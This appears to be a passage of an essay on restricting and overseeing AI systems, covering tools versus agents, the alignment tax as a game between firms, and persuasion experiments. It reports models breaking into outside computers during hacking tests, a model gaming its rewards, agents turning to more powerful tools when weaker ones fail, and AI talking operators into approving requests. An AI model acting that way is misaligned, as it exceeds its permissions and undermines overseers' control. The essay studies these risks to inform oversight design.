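Most of these gains come from acts that no overseer needs to forbid. AlphaGo's moves, for example, affected only a board inside a computer. A bank gains no safety by stopping a model from choosing its own training examples, and it can allow this while refusing the model access to accounts. Language models are also partial evidence against the premise, since they learned a great deal by predicting text that somebody else had collected. Gwern notes, however, that GPT-3, which was trained this way, turned out to be good at imitating agents. A system can therefore gain much of its ability without acting, and somebody can then turn it into an agent with little extra work.

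Events in 2026 weaken the reply in one respect. Trial-and-error training needs environments where a model can act, and developers now build them in bulk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring the company was building them faster than its systems could vet them. When it stopped to check, it flagged over 10 per cent of those in use for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Actions in a training environment are harmless only if the environment is sealed, and even then a faulty environment can teach the model bad habits.

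A tool might also recommend that its owner let it act as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* argues this using the example of a tool that has to find the best plan within its owner's resources. The AI is one of those resources, perhaps the most powerful, so the best plan may be to let it act. The owner can exclude such plans, but then she gets a worse plan, and her competitor may not exclude them.

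Defenders of tools can try to design them without an incentive to word reports for effect. A contributor to the online discussion *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* suggests that a tool would lack this incentive because it would choose its answer separately from how it presents it. The contributor admits that the more precisely we describe such a design, the less confident we can be that almost all powerful systems will follow it.

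Gwern's essay has held up well as a forecast about pure tools. Programming agents run commands, and their users increasingly let them. But many of those agents run inside sandboxes that limit file and network access, and the essay gives much less reason to think those limits will disappear.

### The alignment tax

People who work on AI safety use "alignment tax" to mean the money, time or performance that a developer gives up to build or run a safe system. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a rare figure for one part of this tax. The company monitors its most capable models while they train or use tools, and estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the activity it monitors.

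A firm may be willing to bear the cost of restricting its AI systems but afraid to do so alone. Suppose two firms share a market worth 100. They split it evenly if they behave alike, but a firm that relaxes its limits while the other keeps them takes 70. Keeping the limits costs a firm 10. Relaxing them leads to accidents with an expected cost of 10 to the firm, 10 to its rival (because customers lose trust in both) and 30 to everyone else.

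| | B keeps its limits | B relaxes them |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its limits | A 40, B 40, others 0 | A 10, B 60, others −30 |
| A relaxes them | A 60, B 10, others −30 | A 30, B 30, others −60 |

If B keeps its limits, A earns 60 by relaxing its own and 40 by keeping them. If B relaxes its limits, A earns 30 by relaxing and 10 by not relaxing. A therefore does better by relaxing either way, and so does B. Each ends up with 30 instead of the 40 it would have earned if both had kept their limits, and everyone else bears a cost of 60.

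A firm profits from relaxing its restrictions whenever g + t > a, where g is the revenue it wins from its rival (20 here), t is the tax it saves (10) and a is what its own accidents cost it (10). Cheaper safeguards alone wouldn't stop the race in this example, because even with t at zero the firm would gain 20 and lose 10. The race would stop if accidents cost the firm more than 30, or if customers preferred the restricted product, which would make g negative.

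The table also separates the cost to a firm from the cost to society. When A keeps its limits and B doesn't, A loses 20 in sales and pays 10 for the limits, but society pays only the 10 because B gains the 20. If both firms keep their limits, society pays 20 and avoids accidents that would cost 100. The table leaves out what customers lose when a restricted product does less. If that loss exceeded 80, relaxed limits would be better for society as a whole.

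### A pledge to pause

Anthropic once promised to limit its AI development whatever its rivals did. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company's earlier policy was to stop training once its AI reached a certain threshold, unless it could be certain of safety. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. One executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

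The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to do alone. Anthropic also blamed politics, saying in a statement quoted by Firstpost that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, while safety had yet to gain traction at the federal level in the United States.

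The two-firm game predicts roughly this decision, but Anthropic makes a stronger claim, that pausing alone could make the world less safe than not pausing. In the table, restraint by one firm still halves the cost to everyone else, from 60 to 30. Anthropic's claim would be true if the paused firm's research would have prevented more harm than its models added, which depends on how much safety research requires a frontier model and how careless the rivals are. The policy acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. Every developer can make the same argument by regarding the others as the careless ones, and if all of them act on it, they end up in the bottom right-hand corner of the table.

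An appendix to the policy, already present in the February version, covers commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic aims to follow its industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. This makes sense in the game because, if both firms make such a promise and can check on each other, A can no longer get 60 by relaxing. B will relax too, leaving both with 30. Most of the difficulty is in checking whether the other firm is keeping its promise.

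### What the 2026 failures cost

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of hacking skill. Both companies then slowed some of their work, which the simple game does not predict.

OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers, then decided case by case what could resume. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run of this kind for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI says the engineering brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts interviewed by Fortune estimated that the computing used to investigate the attack cost $4 million to $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for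 two weeks*, 2026). That estimate excludes the delays and the engineers' time, which may well have cost more.

OpenAI also delayed Astra, a model not involved in the attack, because it can find and exploit security flaws. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may be the first time a frontier laboratory has committed to slowing the release of one of its models over such concerns.

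Anthropic paused outside tests of unreleased models' hacking skills, and it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Some of its largest losses of training and engineering time came earlier. In February it threw away three days of training on one model after finding signs that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. The same month it began to move roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped most work on new features. If each engineer spent two months on this, the total was about 25 years of work.

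These pauses show that a competing firm will sometimes accept a substantial alignment tax without being required to. They are weaker evidence that firms would do so under ordinary conditions. The accidents had raised a, the firm's own cost. Alabama's attorney general, for example, opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI. Both companies also slowed down in the same weeks, so each lost less ground to the other than if it had slowed down alone. Anthropic's spring effort came before the July disclosures, but it also protected the company's own models from theft, which is worth doing whatever rivals do.

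The restrictions burdened users too. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work by people who defend computer systems. A firm notices these disruptions when customers complain or leave, but it doesn't suffer the damage from an attack that a delayed defender failed to prevent.

Delay costs a firm and society different amounts. Suppose customers would get $100 million of value a week from a new model and $90 million from the best rival model. If the firm postpones its release by two weeks, customers lose $20 million, and the firm loses two weeks of sales and perhaps some customers for good. Without a rival, customers would lose $200 million. A pause by a single firm can therefore cost society little and the firm a lot. A pause by the whole industry spreads the burden fairly but costs the public more.

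### Buyers and common rules

Buyers can make restriction profitable for developers. In a column for SC Media, Ziv Karliner, co-founder of Pillar Security, advises companies to let an agent act more freely only after they see evidence that it stays within its permissions under realistic attack, that something detects and stops its attempts to exceed them, and that shutdown works. He would let an agent that reconciles invoices read the records and propose corrections, but require separate authorisation before it changes a supplier's bank details or issues a payment. If enough buyers demanded such evidence, a developer with weak limits would lose sales, and g in the game would turn negative.

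Karliner runs a security company and is giving advice, so his column doesn't show how many buyers ask for such evidence. Individual users often choose looser limits. Nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users, for example, allowed at least some commands to run without a prompt. Buyers also have a reason to insist only on limits that protect themselves. Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked, was not a customer in that test, and no customer's checklist would have covered its losses.

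A rule that binds every developer doesn't depend on who the buyers are. In the game, if a regulator made both firms keep their limits, each would pay the tax of 10 and neither would lose sales to the other. Each would earn 40 instead of 30, so firms can have a selfish reason to ask for regulation. Anthropic's policy calls for third parties with authority over all relevant frontier developers. These third parties would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. The company says the world would benefit from having, as soon as possible, a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development.

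Such a rule binds only firms under the regulator's authority. Suppose a third firm in another country ignores the limits and takes 10 in sales from each of the two regulated firms. Each regulated firm now earns 30, the same as in the unregulated race, so it no longer has a selfish reason to support the rule, although the rule still protects everyone else from accidents caused by those two firms. Anthropic therefore wants countries to harmonise their requirements. Governments, like firms, are tempted to let others go first, and the EU has already postponed its human-oversight duty for high-risk systems, which would have applied equally to all providers of those systems.

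## Whether capable systems work through the channels left open

One objection to restricting AI systems is that a capable system may get much the same results through whatever channels remain, above all by getting people to act for it. This objection would hold even if every country enforced the same limits.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A useful system must keep at least one channel to the outside world.
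2. A capable system can bring about many different consequences through that channel.
3. The people at the other end have wide powers, often wider than the ones the system lost.
4. Restriction therefore moves the system's variety to another channel and doesn't remove it.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises allow. Suppose a firm estimates that in 10,000 runs of an agent, the customer list gets out ten times through the agent's e-mail tool, and once because an employee sends it somewhere at the agent's suggestion. The firm removes the tool. Let w be the chance that, in one of those ten runs, the agent turns to an employee instead, and s the chance that the employee goes along with it. The expected number of leaks is then

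1 + 10 × w × s.

If w and s are both 1, there are still 11 leaks, and the restriction has only moved them. If w is a half and s is a fifth, there are two, so removing the tool has prevented nine. The premises are relevant to s, because a system that chooses its words well will succeed more often. They don't address w, which depends on whether the system keeps pursuing a result it can no longer reach directly.

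### Channels that end at a machine

A system with no channel is useless, but the channel doesn't have to lead to a person. Suppose a program controls the vents of a tomato greenhouse, choosing one of ten positions every hour. In a day it can choose among 10²⁴ schedules, or about 80 bits, which is more than the agent with ten fixed tools had in twenty steps. Yet the worst schedule only kills the tomatoes, and the program writes nothing that could persuade anyone.

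The objection applies most strongly to systems that produce text for people, such as assistants, advisers and research tools, because their owners can't remove the readers without losing the benefit.

Builders can also leave a channel open without knowing it, as the break-ins during OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests showed. An overseer who lists only the channels the builders meant to leave open may therefore miss some.

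### A small signal and a large force

Ashby describes a power amplifier that shows how much an operator can control through a narrow channel. When the operator lifts one end of a light rod by an inch, the other end drops and partly blocks an air valve. Less compressed air escapes, so pressure builds up in a bellows, which raises a heavy weight and, with it, a lifting arm. As the weight rises, the valve opens again and the movement stops. So a force of one pound on the lifted end of the rod can move a thousand pounds at the arm through the same distance.

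The machine doesn't create any energy. The operator's effort goes into moving the rod, and the compressed air does the lifting. Ashby remarks that the basic type of amplifier is a boy who can lift big weights because his father lifts them for him. A person who carries out an AI system's suggestion is in the father's position. The system supplies the words, and the person supplies the password, the money or the muscle. (What grows here is force. When earlier sections spoke of amplification, they meant giving a regulator more responses.)

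The amplifier multiplies force but not variety, because H copies the movements of L. If the operator can put L in only eight positions, H has only eight positions too. A limit on bits works in the same way. A system that can send n bits has at most 2ⁿ possible messages, and in any given circumstances those lead to at most 2ⁿ different consequences. How large each consequence is depends on what the message sets in motion. If M is the set of permitted messages and ℓ(m) the loss that follows from message m, the overseer's worst case is

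max ℓ(m), for m in M.

Making M smaller reduces this maximum only if it excludes the worst message.

Suppose a system can only answer yes or no when investors ask whether to sell. If a wrong answer costs 5 per cent, an investor with $10,000 loses $500 and a fund with $1 billion loses $50 million, though each received only one bit. The users of a low-bandwidth oracle therefore have to check every entry on its list of possible answers as well as keep the list short.

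Limiting each answer also does little if the number of answers is unlimited. Ashby imagines somebody looking for one particular atom among the roughly 10⁷³ he estimates are in the visible universe. Testing a million atoms a second would take more than 10⁵⁷ centuries. Asking once a second which half of the remaining atoms contains the right one would take just over four minutes. So with about 243 one-bit answers, a system could direct a questioner to any one of 10⁷³ things.

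A message can also have effects that continue after it is sent. Ashby notes that one regulator can build another whose capacity exceeds its own. If a reader installs a program the system wrote, the limit on message length affects which programs the system could have written, but the installed program may act thousands of times a day.

Still, Ashby points out that most parts of the world don't affect one another. If they all did, turning a page of his book might change the lights and move the table. So although a wide channel lets a system send many different messages, few will have any effect unless the system can tell which words will make a reader act.

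### What the reader can do

Without compressed air, the operator lifts nothing by moving L. Likewise, the effect of a system's output depends on what its readers have the power to do. If a system recommends a fraudulent payment to a clerk who may pay out up to €500, the firm loses at most €500. If it makes the same recommendation to the finance director, the firm may lose everything in the account. The premise that readers have wide powers is therefore true only of some readers, and a firm can choose who reads the output.

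An agent's effective authority can thus include what people do for it, although they may refuse. The clerk's €500 limit doesn't stop her from asking the director to approve a larger payment. If she believes the system's recommendation one time in five, and the director believes her one time in five, the payment goes through one time in 25. Each additional person between the system and the money reduces the risk, as long as each judges the request independently.

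This doesn't help when the readers are the public, because a chatbot's developer can't choose what its users are able to do. Each user has only modest powers, but there are many of them. If a million people read a false rumour about a bank, and 1 per cent of them each withdraw €1,000, the bank loses €10 million of deposits.

### How far a system's words move people

The best evidence on whether AI systems can influence people through text alone comes from experiments on political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest of these. In it, 76,977 British adults rated political statements from 0 to 100, discussed them in writing with one of 19 language models, and rated them again. The conversations covered 707 issues. Compared with a control group, models simply told to be persuasive moved opinions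 by 8.3 points on average, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6.

General ability was only part of the explanation. Ten times as much computing in training went with about 1.6 more points, but one small open model gained about 3 points when the researchers trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more draft replies would change the reader's mind most. That made the small model at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. An overseer therefore can't tell how persuasive a system is from how well it does other work.

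In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June preprint since revised, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how persuasive AI models and skilled people are. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who weren't told whether their partner was a person. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals before and after a written conversation with a median length of 14 minutes.

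| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved opinions | Points by which AI did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards 43 of them had eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

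In the fourth experiment, participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

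For this question, the most useful results are the ones from experiments that narrowed the AI's channel.

| What the researchers took away | Year | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation, leaving one message of 200 words | 2025 | 66 to 71 per cent, depending on the model |
| Length and speed, leaving about 55 words after 92 seconds in place of 294 words at once | 2026 | about 70 per cent |
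| Information about the reader | 2025 | nearly all (the loss averaged 0.4 points) |

Cutting the length of messages by four-fifths removed less than a third of their persuasive effect, so the number of words, like the number of bits, is a poor guide to how persuasive a message is. But under these limits the AI lost its whole advantage over the coached debaters and was only as persuasive as they were. An overseer who limits length and speed can hope for a system that is only as persuasive as a very good debater, which is an improvement but hardly safe in itself. Hiding information about the reader from the system, which Chalmers recommended for boxed AIs, achieved very little in these experiments, although a far more capable system might make better use of it.

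The length limit probably worked by reducing the number of factual claims, which fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted the effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their feeling that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

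### Would trained operators hold out?

Participants in both studies were members of the public who took part online, and their job wasn't to check an AI system's output. There are good reasons to expect operators who do that job to be harder to persuade. They have written instructions, colleagues to ask and a job to lose, whereas a participant who changes her mind about a policy breaks no rule and loses nothing if she is wrong. The online essay *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* compares operators to prison guards, who rarely let prisoners go, even those more intelligent than they are.

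A guard can hold out because he doesn't have to consider the prisoner's arguments. A contributor to the online discussion *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* would treat an AI system that asks for its release the same way. As with the off switch, one response, here a refusal, is enough for any number of arguments. This is a good policy for an operator when a system asks for wider permissions, but it doesn't work for the system's ordinary advice, because the system is useless to the firm unless she accepts some of that advice.

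Knowing that a machine is trying to persuade them doesn't seem to protect people much. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which an AI model argued for one of the two leading candidates. Participants knew it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), but it still moved them more than television-style video adverts typically do. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2026) attached labels to AI-written policy messages. Nearly 95 per cent of the people who saw an AI label believed it, but the messages moved them about as much as they moved other readers. Distrust may protect people better than a label. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces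 persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive in chats meant to correct economic misconceptions when people thought it politically biased.

Expertise probably helps too, but the 2026 experiments give only weak evidence of how much. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Both groups were ordinary people, and the figures measure the AI's lead, not its total effect, so they are of little use for predicting how it would affect an engineer who has run the same plant for twenty years.

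Even a modest shift in confidence could matter if many decisions are close. Suppose an operator handles 1,000 requests from a system and approves those she is at least 90 per cent sure about. If her confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 100, she approves 100. If the system's arguments raise her confidence in each request by 14 points, about as much as the AI shifted opinions, she approves 240. The figure is only illustrative, because it treats confidence in a request like agreement with a policy, but it shows that an average shift that would leave most firm opinions intact could more than double approvals.

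Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, has played a boxed AI that tries to talk a volunteer into releasing it, but the players kept the conversations secret and he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". A firm could learn more by adapting the test with planted errors and attaching a persuasive argument to only half of the bad recommendations. If its operators reject 18 out of 20 without an argument but only 11 out of 20 with one, the difference gives a rough estimate of how much the arguments sway them. The firm might also find that operators often accept bad recommendations without an argument. In Anthropic's study, most testers approved a dangerous command that came with no argument in its favour.

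### Systems that stop when they meet a limit

The acts that a restriction prevents turn up elsewhere, as the rerouting argument predicts, only if the system keeps pursuing the same result. If a shop owner removes her agent's refund tool and the agent tells the next customer that it can't make refunds, no acts have moved to another channel, and w in the formula for leaks is zero. Most software behaves this way. A payroll program that can't open its table of hours, for example, stops with an error message.

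This is a strong reply, and it explains why restrictions work so well on ordinary programs. Agents are different because their developers train them to finish tasks, and a task can supply the goal that the argument depends on. In the benchmark of needlessly powerful tools, for example, agents used those tools much more often after weaker ones had failed. They took another way to do the job when the usual one was closed, and nothing suggests that they were hostile. Similarly, an agent that needs to issue a refund but lacks the access might innocently ask a colleague who has it, and the shop would usually be glad.

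The goal can also come from somebody else, such as an attacker who has planted instructions in a web page. Some harm needs no goal at all. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption. Suppose an AI adviser recommends the same cheap supplier to 500 hospitals, and the supplier goes bankrupt. The adviser pursued nothing against anyone's wishes, and limiting its access to the ordering system would not have helped, because the hospitals placed the orders themselves.

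### One channel to watch

Even when a restriction shifts a system's variety into the channels left open, the overseer may gain. If a single text channel replaces ten tools, she has one channel to monitor, one log to keep and one off switch to test, and she can assign her best reviewers to it. A system that needs someone's help also has to ask for it, and the request leaves a record that a direct action might not have left.

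How much a restriction helps depends on which channels it closes and which it leaves open. Suppose an agent can request payments through a form with a listed payee and a cap of €500, and can also e-mail staff. The firm worries about payments and removes the form. If the agent's work still requires payments, it will now ask for them by e-mail. Simple software could check every request on the form, but by e-mail the agent can ask for any sum, for any reason, in any words. Since a system's variety depends largely on its freest channel, it makes sense to narrow the widest channels first and to keep the narrow ones that people need.

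A reviewer who reads a system's arguments all day may be persuaded by them, like any other reader. Software can do some of the reviewing without reading the arguments, as Claude Code's automatic check does. This works when a system's actions are separate from what it writes about them. A tool-only system produces only text, so a reviewer who skips the text has nothing to review.

### Vetting, delay and readers without authority

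An overseer can have an answer checked for errors before anybody acts on it. The persuasion experiments suggest that this should be somebody's explicit task, since ordinary readers were so poor at noticing falsehoods. But a checker who only looks for errors will pass an answer that misleads by leaving things out. Suppose a system recommends supplier A and gives twelve true facts about A without mentioning that supplier B charges half as much. To discover the omission, the checker has to repeat part of the research.

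The overseer can also make people wait before they decide. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month, and in the 2026 ones about 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. If operators resemble the participants, a month's delay would remove more than half of a system's influence on them. Few decisions can wait that long, and these follow-ups don't show how much of the effect wears off overnight. Even if none of it does, a short delay gives the operator time to look up supplier B, though it may only postpone the mistake if nobody checks.

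Several reviewers are harder to convince than one if their judgments are independent. If all three reviewers must approve a recommendation, and each would accept a certain bad one one time in five, it will get through less than one time in a hundred. But they read the same text and probably have the same training. If the argument works on all of them for the same reason, the chance could remain close to one in five.

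Finally, the firm can separate reading from acting. One employee reads the system's answers in full but can't order anything. If she agrees with a recommendation, she fills in a form with a supplier, a product and an amount, and a manager who has never seen the system's text decides whether to place the order. The system can then affect the manager only through those three fields.

The employee may still believe a bad recommendation and fill in the form in good faith, so the manager has to judge the request on its merits. Because she doesn't see the system's argument, it can't mislead her directly, but she also can't notice that it was wrong. She would approve an order for 400 pumps that looks normal for the season, although she would have seen from the system's text that the system had confused two factories. If the firm adds a field for reasons to the form, she can judge better, but the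 system's argument then reaches her in the employee's words.
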